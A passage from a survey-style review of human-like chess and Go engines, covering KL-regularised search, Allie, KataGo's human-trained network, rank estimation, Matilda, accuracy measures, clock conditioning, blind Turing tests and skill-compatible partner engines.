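Suppose that people choose between two moves with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that the less popular move is slightly better, with a value of 0.6 against 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the two weights are 0.6 · e⁵ ≈ 89 and 0.4 · e⁶ ≈ 161, so the engine plays the better move about 64% of the time and the more popular one about 36%. With λ = 1, the more popular move would still lead by 0.58 to 0.42, close to the human probabilities, and with λ = 0.01 the engine would almost always play the better move. A move that people almost never play stays rare at λ = 0.1, because its weight is proportional to its human probability. A third move with a human probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.7 would be played only about 0.4% of the time, despite being the best of the three.

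Programmers can get this effect in chess or Go with an existing algorithm. Earlier theoretical work had shown that AlphaZero's kind of Monte Carlo tree search approximately solves a closely related problem, with the divergence reversed to D(h‖π). In the two-move example, that version gives 0.37 and 0.63, almost the same answer. The constant in front of the search's exploration term, usually written c_puct, controls how closely the engine follows the human policy. The engine reproduces the policy when the constant is very large and follows the values alone when it is very small.

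Jacob and colleagues tried this with three Maia networks and a Go network they trained on about 73,000 professional games. The networks supplied both the policy and the value, and each search ran for 50 simulations. The table gives move-matching accuracy without search, at the best c_puct, and at the lowest c_puct they tried, where the search follows the human policy least.

| Network and players | No search | Best setting | Lowest setting |
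|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw accuracy drop when they added search to Maia. The last column suggests that this was likely because their search was not constrained enough. Even at the best settings, the gains from search are small. For players rated 1100, the gain is barely larger than the measurement error, but it grows with the players' strength. Search also helped more when a network had to predict the moves of players stronger than those it had learned from. The difference between average and strong players therefore seems to resemble the effect of adding a little search to a policy.

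Search had a much larger effect on strength. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, equivalent to a lead of more than 380 rating points, while also predicting people's moves better. But Jacob and colleagues did not test the engine against people. A program's lead over a version of itself that blunders more often may not carry over to human opponents, so these results left open whether such an engine would be an even match for experts.

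### Allie searches where a person would think

Allie keeps play human-like at expert level in fast chess. Its transformer network reads a game as a sequence of tokens, with one token for each of 1,968 possible moves. Each move is written as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4. Tokens for the two players' ratings and the time limit come before the first move. The network is never given the board position, so it has to work it out from the moves. It still learned the rules. Its most probable move was practically always legal in real games, and legal 99.9% of the time in games made of random moves.

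From the sequence so far, the network produces three outputs: a policy for the next move, the number of seconds a person would think about it, and a value for the position. Zhang and colleagues trained all three together on 91 million Lichess blitz games, minimising for each move *i*

−ln p(mᵢ) + (t̂ᵢ − tᵢ)² + (v̂ᵢ − v)².

Here p(mᵢ) is the probability the network assigned to the move the person played, t̂ᵢ and tᵢ are the predicted and actual thinking times, v̂ᵢ is the predicted result, and v is the actual result, from −1 for a black win to 1 for a white win. The training uses no engine evaluations. Even so, Allie's values predicted the results of games about as well as Stockfish's, which don't take the players' strength into account.

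Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, but were too short when people thought longest. Resigning is another token in Allie's vocabulary. Allie would have resigned in 86% of the positions where a person did, and in only 0.1% of the others.

The thinking-time output also decides how much Allie searches. The number of simulations is

N = ⌊c · t̂⌋,

with *c* chosen so that the average is 50. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, Allie would run 10 simulations for a recapture that a person would play in one second and 150 for a decision that would take 15. A person's long think usually marks a position where the obvious move may be wrong, so the extra simulations go where a blunder is most likely.

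In tree search, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of simulations, N, grows. Without a correction, Allie would follow the human policy least in the positions where it searched most. Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the exploration constant in proportion to √N, which keeps λ the same in every position. Longer searches then improve the estimates of Q without reducing the weight given to the human policy.

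### Thousands of games against people

To test whether Allie matches its opponents' strength, Zhang and colleagues put four versions of it on Lichess, along with the original Maia. For each opponent, they used the Maia network closest to that person's rating. The five systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people.

They measured the outcome with skill calibration error. They sorted the games into groups by the human player's rating, each 200 points wide, and computed for each group *B*

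SCE(B) = |performance rating of the engine − average rating of its opponents|.

A performance rating is the rating that a player's score against a set of opponents implies. An engine that scores 50% against players averaging 1500 performs at 1500, so its error is zero. If it scores 75%, the international federation's conversion table adds 193 points, so its error is 193. An engine that performs 193 points below its opponents' average has the same error.

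| System | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100 players | Performance against 2500 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always the top move at a 2500 setting | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, simulations in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

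The version that always played its most probable move still performed 240 points below its strongest opponents, so removing randomness isn't enough to make an imitation an expert. Search helped much more, and allocating simulations by thinking time added another 210 points against the strongest group with the same average amount of computation.

The difference between mean errors of 49 and 80 is less certain. If the games were spread evenly, each system played fewer than 200 in each rating group, and chance alone would typically move a group's performance rating by about 25 points. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap of almost 400 points between the first and last versions of Allie against the strongest players. Zhang and colleagues describe this as grandmaster strength, since 2500 is the usual threshold for that title. But the title depends on over-the-board ratings, and Lichess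 ratings are often higher, so many of these opponents were probably somewhat weaker than grandmasters.

Both kinds of search left overall move-matching accuracy almost unchanged and improved it only for players rated about 2300 and above. Rare blunders can therefore lower an engine's rating by hundreds of points while barely affecting how well it predicts people's moves, as in the example of the 40-move game.

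In an optional survey after each game, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. One player contrasted Allie's reasonable mistakes with the absurd ones of Stockfish's lowest level. Another, rated 2038, who played the version without search, complained that it gave away a piece in what looked like a bad sacrifice, for no apparent reason. Players also often criticised Allie for blundering late in the game and for thinking too long when there was only one sensible move.

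All the players knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced what they noticed. This may explain the complaint about late blunders, because Allie's predictions of human moves become more accurate towards the end of a game. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person. The trial is good evidence that Allie can give people of very different strengths an even game, and weaker evidence that it feels human to them. The trial covers only blitz, which is the source of most of the available data.

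### KataGo's human-trained network

In July 2024, KataGo gained a second network, which was trained on many human games. The release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, use one position to show what it learned. At 20 kyu, the network predicts that Black will simply follow White's last move and play in contact with it. At 1 dan, it predicts moves that respect good local shape. At 9 dan, it predicts a move at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

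The same network covers all these levels through skill conditioning. According to the documentation of KataGo's analysis engine, users can choose any rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan and give the two players different ranks. They can also choose between modern openings and those popular before AlphaZero. For professional play, they choose a year between 1800 and 2023 instead. The year matters because Go fashions change. The forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* describes a sharp shift around 2017 and 2018 in the network's predictions of how readily professionals invade a corner at the 3-3 point, just as AlphaZero's games were becoming known.

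To imitate a rank, KataGo's developers recommend choosing moves at random according to the probabilities the human-trained network assigns them, with no search. They expect this to work up to a fairly high dan level, above which the network alone becomes too weak. The release notes compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" ("reading" is Go players' word for calculation). At lower ranks, using the network to guide an ordinary search usually makes play too strong, because even a few simulations solve tactical problems that players of that rank would miss.

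For human-style play at a higher level, the documentation recommends choosing moves with probability proportional to

h(a) · exp(u(a)/0.5),

where u(a) is KataGo's measure of how good a move is, combining the chance of winning with the score. This is the formula from KL-regularised search with λ = 0.5. The resemblance is no coincidence, since KataGo's developer, David Wu, is the second author of the paper by Jacob and colleagues. Suppose that people play two moves equally often and one of them is worse by 0.5, which corresponds to about 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. The worse move then gets 37% of the other's probability. If it is worse by 1, it gets 14%.

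Here the values come from KataGo's superhuman network, whereas Allie and the experiments of Jacob and colleagues use values learned from human games. KataGo can therefore reject a popular move for reasons that no human player would find. A superhuman engine also normally searches poor moves very little, so its values for many of the moves that people play are unreliable. To correct for this, the documentation suggests spending about half the search on likely human moves.

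With another setting, KataGo's search uses human-like replies, which shifts its evaluations towards the result expected if people of the chosen rank played on. A user can apply this setting to the opponent alone to find moves that a person of that rank is likely to answer badly. The documentation describes these uses as experimental.

### Do the rank settings hold up?

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested whether the network plays at the rank it is set to. Enough human opponents would have been hard to find, so they used programs of known rank: GNU Go, at about 8 kyu, and Pachi, at settings of 3 kyu and 2 dan. If the network plays at the right rank, it should win half its games against an opponent of that rank.

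| KataGo's rank and opponent | Most probable move | Random move from the policy | In-between method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu, GNU Go | 82.5% | 28.0% | 51% |
| 3 kyu, Pachi | 97.5% | 38.5% | 49% |
| 2 dan, Pachi | 96.0% | 24.5% | 48% |

The engine was far too strong when it played the most probable move, as Maia's weaker networks are, and too weak when it followed the recommended method. Hsueh and Ikeda attribute the weakness to remaining inaccuracies in the policy and to the fact that a single terrible move, chosen by bad luck, can lose the game. Imitations of amateurs may therefore have the same weakness as imitations of experts.

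The in-between method raises every probability to a power ρ slightly above 1 and rescales them. This makes rare blunders much rarer while hardly changing the likely moves. With ρ = 1.2, a policy of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.62 and 0.38, while a move with a probability of 0.01 falls to about 0.004 before rescaling. Hsueh and Ikeda chose the power for each rank separately by trying several values and looking for a win rate near 50% against the same opponent. The best powers were 1.2, 1.05 and 1.2, with no clear pattern, so users could not predict the right one for another rank. Pachi and GNU Go may also punish different mistakes than a person would.

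Some anecdotal evidence from players points the same way. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a recent beginner with an estimated rank of 18 to 20 kyu reported regularly beating the 10 kyu setting. Another user attributed this to the small number of training games by weak players. But a third user thought the beginner's moves looked better than 20 kyu, and one player's experience is not conclusive.

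Hsueh and Ikeda also found that the network plays too far from the opponent's last move. People tend to answer nearby, and weaker players do so more often. Giving nearby moves extra weight raised move-matching accuracy from 40.0% to 46.8% at 16 kyu and from 56.3% to 57.8% at 9 dan. Hsueh and Ikeda describe the network as receiving no recent positions, but according to KataGo's documentation, users should turn on the move history for human-like play because people react to recent moves. If the history was off in these tests, part of the gain may have come from replacing information that the network could have used directly.

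A stronger program's judgement again helped to predict the moves of stronger players. Mixing the human-trained policy with that of KataGo's ordinary self-play network raised accuracy on professional games from 55.5% to 56.8% for games from 2012, and from 56.6% to 58.6% for games from 2022.

### Estimating a player's rank from a few games

To adapt to a new opponent, an engine needs an estimate of their strength. Ordinary ratings use only results, so they need many games. A network that predicts moves at every rank can get more information from each game. The discussion following the *KataGo v1.15.x* announcement gives a simple way to do this, which is to add up, for each rank, the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the player's moves, and see which rank has the highest total.

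Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, developed a more elaborate version. For each game, they compute the geometric mean of the probabilities that KataGo's human-trained network assigns to the player's moves at each of ten ranks, from 10 kyu to 9 dan. They add each move's strength score from an earlier network by Chen and colleagues, and the number of points the moves lose according to a superhuman engine. Another model learns to estimate the player's rank from all these numbers.

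| Games available | Go, new method | Go, earlier method | Chess, new method | Chess, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 79.5% |

The figures are the percentage of attempts in which the method chose exactly the right group. Go had 11 groups, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, and chess had eight, each 200 rating points wide. Given a single game of Go, the method chose the right group or one next to it 83% of the time.

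The superhuman engine's evaluations added almost nothing to accuracy. With ten games of Go, accuracy stayed at about 80% without them but fell to 73% without the human policies. The particular mistakes a player makes seem to be more informative than how many points they lose. Models of weaker players also helped tell strong players apart. The 7 dan policy hardly distinguishes an 8 dan player from a 9 dan player, because it assigns fairly high probabilities to both players' moves. The 1 dan policy separates them better, because it assigns low probabilities to more of the stronger player's moves.

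The test was easier than estimating the rank of one new opponent. Kuboki and colleagues drew the 10 or 20 games at random from all players in a rank group, which averages out individual styles. Twenty games by one person would share that person's habits, so accuracy would probably be lower.

### Matilda adds calculation to Maia-3

The most direct evidence on what imitation misses comes from *Matilda*, whose engine, also called Matilda, keeps intuition and calculation in separate parts. Maia-3 first proposes the 16 moves to which it assigns the highest probability. Stockfish then scores them, and a small network combines both outputs to raise or lower each move's probability. As in UniMaia, these corrections start at zero. KL-regularised search uses a fixed formula to weigh human habits against a move's value, whereas Matilda learns the weighting from the moves strong players choose in games.

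Even for players rated above 3000 on Lichess, Maia-3's list of 16 moves contains the move they played 99.7% of the time. But Maia-3 often fails to identify which of several plausible moves holds up under calculation.

The next table shows how much Matilda reduced the average loss on the moves people played. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment that compared networks trained on the same games with and without the engine's scores, to isolate the effect of those scores.

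| Player's rating | Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Effect of Stockfish's scores | Effect of Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2800 | 0.5–0.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 12.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

In the smaller experiment, the network without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on elite games does not explain the gains. The scores helped most, by 41%, in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player avoided it. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz, and some of the test games were slower, but in blitz alone Matilda's gain above 3000 was still 18.5%, and its move-matching accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

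Matilda received engine scores only for the slower games between 2500 and 2800, and for no games below 2500, so in most positions below 2800 it had no scores to add. The jump at 2800 therefore does not mean that players below that level don't calculate. Jacob and colleagues had already found a benefit from search for players rated 1900.

Cheating is a more serious worry, because if some elite accounts secretly used engines, an engine's scores would help to predict their moves. Before filtering, at least three quarters of the decisions in the samples above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. *Matilda* excludes these accounts, but some cheats may have escaped detection.

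An experiment in Go makes this explanation less likely. It used KataGo's human-trained network instead of Maia-3 and KataGo's search instead of Stockfish. The search reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The earlier professionals played before superhuman Go engines were available, so they must have found the moves by their own calculation. Search made almost no difference for amateurs of 5 dan and above.

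*Matilda* measures how well its model predicts recorded moves, but *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style, also measured Matilda's strength. Matilda was the strongest of the models compared, although its rating depends heavily on the method. The rating formula gives 3009 from 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, which corresponds to dropping only about three points. Dropping three more would have lowered the rating by about 120. A calculation using Matilda's games against all its opponents gives 2674, with a margin of 39. All of those opponents were programs, so neither rating shows how Matilda would fare against the elite players whose moves it predicts.

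## How is human-likeness measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most claims that an engine plays like a person rest on move-matching accuracy. This is easy to compute on millions of recorded moves, and it clearly separates Maia from a weakened Stockfish. But it barely changed when search improved Allie from an easy opponent for experts to an even match, so an engine can score well and still imitate people poorly. Researchers therefore also measure the probability a model assigns to the human's move, the quality of the moves it plays, its strength and its thinking time. A few have asked players whether they can tell the engine from a person.

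### Why no model can reach 100%

Move-matching accuracy counts only the model's most probable move, and people disagree about what to play. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the right move in a position, while 10% choose each of six wrong moves. No prediction can be correct more than 40% of the time in that position. Over a test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of players who choose the most popular move in each position.

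Another human player, scored as if they were an engine, would match only 22% of the moves in this position, while the best model would match 40%. The 22% is the chance that two people picked at random from the same group would choose the same move (0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22). High accuracy therefore shows that a model predicts moves well, which isn't quite the same as imitating a player well.

Nobody can directly measure the ceiling on how often a model can match human moves, because most positions in real games occur only once (Maia Chess), leaving no record of what other players would have done. *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), a post by Marcus, the developer of the engine Chessbook-1, gives a guess of about 60%. His later post, *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (2026), reports that Chessbook-1 matched 63.5% of blitz moves by players rated above 2600, so the ceiling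 must be higher for the strongest players. It also rises when a model has more information. Maia Chess reports up to 65% for models fine-tuned on one person's games, but even a perfect model of one person would fall short of 100%, because the same person may choose differently on another day.

Accuracy also depends on the test positions, so two engines' scores are comparable only if they come from the same positions. Maia-2 averaged 53.3% in its developers' test and 52.0% on the positions that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3, but scored about 50% on Marcus's blitz positions.

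Accuracy figures also have to come from the same task to be comparable. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 80% to 84%, compared with 47% to 53% for Maia. Its program uses strategic rules from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre, to classify one candidate move at a time as played or not played. The two classes were balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time. Maia has to pick the player's move from all the legal ones, and a random choice among 30 would be right about 3% of the time. If the program wrongly accepted 20% of the moves that the player rejected, it would leave about six false candidates in a typical position. When Skidanov and colleagues tried to predict how likely each move was, they could not match Maia.

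### Why the most probable move is too strong

If 40% of the players an engine imitates find the right move and the other 60% are spread over six mistakes, each less common than the right move, an engine that always plays its most probable move will get the position right every time. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing the 1100 version of Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players.

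In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a committee can beat its best member. They start with an ideal model, whose policy is exactly the average of the policies of the people who produced its training data. If it samples its moves from that policy, its expected result is the average of those people's results, which cannot be higher than the best person's. In the example, if the right move scores 1 and the others 0, sampling scores 0.4 on average.

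To do better, the engine has to favour the more probable moves by lowering its temperature τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, as Hsueh and Ikeda did to make KataGo's human-trained network blunder less. At τ = 1 the policy is unchanged, and the right move has a probability of 0.40. That probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 0.73, at τ = 0.5 and approaches 1 as τ approaches zero.

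To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on Lichess games, each limited to players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions where avoiding a mistake made a large difference. The networks earned these ratings against Stockfish, so their results against people might differ.

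A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. At temperature zero, an engine always plays the most probable move, which works like a vote among the players it learned from. The vote removes only the mistakes on which those players disagree. Most weaker players would make the tempting but mistaken pawn advance to b6, so the engine makes it too. Such an engine can therefore still make recognisably human mistakes while being several hundred rating points too strong overall.

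### Sampling and the cost of rare moves

An engine that samples from its policy makes mistakes as often as people do if the policy is accurate. But sampling also makes small inaccuracies in the policy matter more. Marcus gives the extreme case of a model that always gives the right move a probability of 95% and weird blunders the other 5%. Its most probable move would always be right, but if it sampled its moves, it would blunder twice on average in a 40-move game and get through only 13% of such games without a blunder.

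The probability a model gives to the human's move is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, because a model whose first choice is wrong still gets credit for the probability it gave the move the human played. Researchers usually report the geometric mean of this probability over all positions, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. The best current models average about 28% by this measure on blitz games.

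Even this measure changes little when a model makes rare blunders. If a model scores 27.9% and we shift 1% of its probability in every position to absurd moves that nobody plays, its score falls to 27.6%, a change as small as the differences between leading models. Yet an engine sampling from the altered policy would play at least one absurd move in a third of its 40-move games.

A more direct check is to sample moves from the policy and score them with a superhuman engine. Researchers can then compare the average centipawn loss, or the share of blunders, with that of human moves in the same positions. These figures show whether an engine errs as much as people do, but not whether it makes the same errors.

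### What the clock adds

People play worse when they are short of time, but the Maia models train on data that leaves out most time trouble, and none of them receives the clock as input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested how much this matters by adding four tokens to the 64 that represent the board's squares in Maia-3's architecture. One represents the time control (the starting time and any seconds added per move), two represent the players' remaining time, and the last summarises how quickly the players made the previous eight plies.

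Two models with 23 million parameters were trained on the same Lichess games for the same number of steps, one with the real clock information and the other with constant values in its place. The test set contained about 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026, almost half of them from blitz and the rest from faster "bullet" and slower "rapid" games.

| Time left, as a share of starting time | Accuracy without clock | Accuracy with clock | Gain in points |
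|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.18% | 54.76% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 58.60% | 59.41% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 58.45% | 59.60% | 1.15 |
| Less than 5% | 56.61% | 59.05% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 55.46% | 56.19% | 0.73 |

The overall gain of 0.73 points was modest because most positions arise with plenty of time left. The gain was slightly larger for strong players, at 0.91 points for ratings of 2100 to 2500 and 0.61 for 1200 to 1500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically. Three more pairs of models, trained for a quarter as long, gave similar results, with average gains of 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in the worst time trouble.

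The quality of the sampled moves is more informative. People's average loss rose from 60 centipawns with ample time to 136 in the worst time trouble. The model without the clock played too weakly when people had time and too strongly when they did not, as expected from a policy that averages over both. In the worst time trouble, its moves were 14.9 centipawns better than people's. The model with the clock played moves 1.4 centipawns worse than people's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

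Blunder rates show the same pattern. In positions where the player had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. Most of these positions come late in the game and tend to differ from earlier ones, so the better match could have come from the board instead of the clock. To check, Dziwniel and Lu kept the same positions but gave the model with the clock readings from a player with plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0%, so the clock information alone accounts for the difference.

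Thinking time was the output that improved most with the clock. In the worst time trouble, people took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. An engine that took three seconds per move while its opponent was rushing would be recognizable as an engine, even if its moves were human-like. The models also predict a separate time for each possible move, so an obvious recapture can be quick and a risky sacrifice slow in the same position. With the clock, the average error was 2.33 seconds when the prediction used the move the person actually played, and 3.75 seconds when it ignored the move. Allie predicted a single time for the whole position, which may explain why people who played it complained that it thought too long when only one move made sense.

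Including clock times also raised the model's accuracy in predicting the game's result from 60.8% to 64.9%. Resignations remained hard to predict. The share of predicted resignations that were real rose from 20% to 29%, but the share of real resignations that the model caught fell from 50% to 45%.

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger model and compared it with the released Maia-3 of the same size. Their model led by only 0.42 points on the kinds of position that Maia-3 trained on, but by 1.34 on the full test set and by 4.92 in the worst time trouble. When they replaced the clock readings in each position with those from another position, 4.3 of the 4.92 points disappeared. Maia-3 is therefore almost as good as their model at imitating blitz players who have time to think, but its published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it imitates players in time trouble.

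The experiment is careful, and the matched pair makes it convincing about what the clock contributes. But its results on blunders and thinking time come from one pair of models, and no study has had people play against them. Players may judge an engine by a few conspicuous moments that barely affect averages over a million positions.

### Otter's larger gains

*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from the clock. The Otter model has 15.3 million parameters and was trained on 117 million rapid games. Its input includes the last 20 moves (counting both players), the time control and the remaining time. On 1.1 million positions from later games, a version with only the board and ratings matched 47.6% of moves. Adding the move history raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. The clock contributed 2.4 points, three times as much as in Dziwniel and Lu's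 experiment, even though rapid games leave players more time.

A weak baseline is the most likely explanation. The version without history or clock was more than 5 points below Maia-2's published accuracy, although Maia-2 also uses only the board and the ratings. Adding history raised accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with only 1.4 in the small version of Maia-3. History and clock should add very little in the first ten plies, because the earlier moves can usually be worked out from the board and the players have used little of their time. Yet together they raised accuracy in those plies by 12.6 points, from 39.5% to 52.1%. The basic version had probably learned openings badly, which left more room for any extra input to help.

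Otter's final accuracy is 2 points above the published figure for Maia-2, but the two figures were measured on different positions, and Otter's test covered only rapid games. Using the clock raised Otter's accuracy by at least 2 points in all 11 rating groups, which supports the finding that the clock helps at every level. The result is poor evidence of how much the clock would help a stronger model.

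Tarun Kumar S also writes that blunders are "systematically underpredicted" and calls this intrinsic to training on human games. This is true of a model's most probable move, because a particular blunder is seldom the most popular choice. Still, when a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia's top prediction is that exact move about a quarter of the time. The full policy need not underpredict blunders, since the blunder rate of Dziwniel and Lu's sampled moves was within 0.2 percentage points of the human rate.

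### Equal accuracy, unequal strength

Marcus's October 2026 comparison of Chessbook-1, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie, shows that accuracy can leave out a lot. All the test games were from September 2026, after every model's training data ended. One set contained 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, the kind that suits Maia-3. The other contained 30,000 positions from games at any speed. Marcus also graded the engines out of 100 on several abilities.

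| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Move-matching accuracy, blitz | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Probability given to the human's move, blitz | 27.3% | 27.6% | 27.9% |
| Grade for matching players' strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Grade for play in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Grade for predicting thinking time | 98 | Not predicted | 73 |

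Predicting single moves accurately evidently doesn't guarantee that an engine will play at the right level. The engines' accuracies on blitz are statistically tied, but their grades for strength differ widely. Allie 2.0 predicts moves best but has the lowest grade for strength. According to Marcus, Allie 2.0 drifts from the target strength at both low and high ratings, while Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings.

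When games of all speeds are counted together, the ranking also changes with the players' ratings. Among players rated above 2400, Chessbook-1 and Allie 2.0 both matched 61.6% of moves, while Maia-3 matched 58.6%. Most of these players were playing bullet, which Maia-3 never trained on. In blitz, the three engines were level at ratings of 2400 to 2600.

Marcus's results call for some caution because Marcus built Chessbook-1, one of the three engines. It was designed to match players' strength at every rating and speed, and it comes first on that measure, the one Marcus cared about most. Marcus also chose the tests and decided how to convert the results into grades. A grade of 81 has no natural meaning, unlike the skill calibration error in Allie's trial, which is in rating points. However, Marcus reports that Allie 2.0 predicts moves better and concedes that the test on games of every speed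 is unfair to Maia-3. The accuracy figures are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the gap in how well the engines match players' strength needs confirmation from someone who didn't build one of them.

Matching a player's strength is not enough to match their moves either. In the same comparison, a version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating chose the human's move only 24% to 40% of the time.

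### Positions that people would not reach

Accuracy tests use positions from games between people. An engine that plays a whole game, alone or with a very different partner, may reach positions unlike any in its training data. Maia's measured accuracy may therefore not carry over to research that uses it as a simulated partner.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study that teamed Maia with Leela, checked indirectly whether Maia's play was human-like. No human moves exist for the positions the team reached, so the study looked for known human habits. Maia castled more often than Leela and brought its pieces into play more readily, as chess clubs teach beginners to do. Leela made more moves that stayed on one side of the board. But Maia didn't avoid moving pieces backwards any more than Leela did, although a reluctance to retreat was one of the human biases expected in the study. Most of the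 habits persisted, which is somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show that Maia would choose the same move as a person in any particular position.

### Can players tell?

The most direct way to measure human-likeness is to let people play without telling them whether their opponent is a person or an engine, then ask them which they think it was. Allie's trial did not use this method.

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) ran a blind test with 24 chess players. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. The opponents included an experimenter rated around 1100 and Stockfish at reduced strength. According to the Chess.com article *Can you tell a human opponent from a machine?*, the games began from positions ten moves into a grandmaster's rapid games, chosen so that neither side had a forcing tactical move. Starting there kept memorised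 openings from revealing whether an opponent was human.

The players relatively often called the weakened Stockfish's moves "strange", which is consistent with the complaints about handicapped engines and with those engines' low move-matching scores. Eisma and colleagues conclude that a Turing test in a game where computers are superhuman mainly tests whether the program can find the inferior moves that people play, not necessarily whether it is intelligent. Human-like engines, however, are built to find those moves.

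In an informal test on Chess.com, *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, players guessed whether their anonymous opponents, which included Maia, were bots. The organiser was impressed by how human Maia's play was, but this evidence is anecdotal.

Players in blind tests can notice things that no accuracy score includes, such as an odd pause or a plan that the engine suddenly abandons, but the tests are much less precise. Eisma and colleagues' design gives 48 games per opponent, so if players called an opponent human in half of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The only human opponent was one person with one style and one rating. A program could also seem human to stronger players by losing to them believably, but might not fool anyone at its own level.

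## Does a strong engine make a better partner when it allows for a weaker teammate?

Superhuman engines often leave a weaker teammate in positions the teammate can't handle. Chess players who copy an engine's move often can't follow it up, because the move works only if they then play several other difficult moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly concludes that the sequences engines recommend in analysis are often beyond most players, particularly non-experts.

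In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build engines without this fault. They call an engine skill-compatible if a much weaker player could take over from it at any moment and still do well. The engine doesn't have to explain its moves, but it does have to play well enough to beat strong opponents.

### Two team games

In both of the games Hamade and colleagues used, a team of a strong senior and a weak junior plays each colour. The juniors were copies of Maia 1100, which imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The opposing senior was always Leela, running 1,500 simulations per move. They estimate its rating at about 3,050, which is superhuman. A senior that scores 50% against Leela's team is therefore as good a partner for Maia as Leela is.

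In the coin-toss game, a fair coin decides before each move whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the teammates can't consult each other. The senior has to be ready for its partner to take over on any move, like a self-driving car that may hand control back to the driver.

The other game is a popular chess variant called hand and brain. The senior, as the brain, names a type of piece, and the junior, as the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. The hand draws its move at random from Maia's policy, so the brain can't predict the move with certainty. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described making allowances for a weaker hand in this game by naming a piece that suits that player, even though it isn't objectively best.

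The position with the white pawn on b5 shows why this can make sense. The tempting advance and the correct capture are both pawn moves. If Maia gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and no other pawn move is likely, a brain that names the pawn will get the mistaken advance five times out of eight. If the position is worth 0.6 after the advance and 0.9 after the capture, naming the pawn is worth about 0.71 on average. If naming the rook would reliably lead to a move worth 0.8, the brain should name the rook, even though the best move is a pawn move.

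### Three ways to allow for a partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior. One, the tree agent, adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. The search takes both its policy and its values from Maia, so the agent looks for moves that turn out well if everyone keeps playing roughly like Maia. It uses no superhuman engine.

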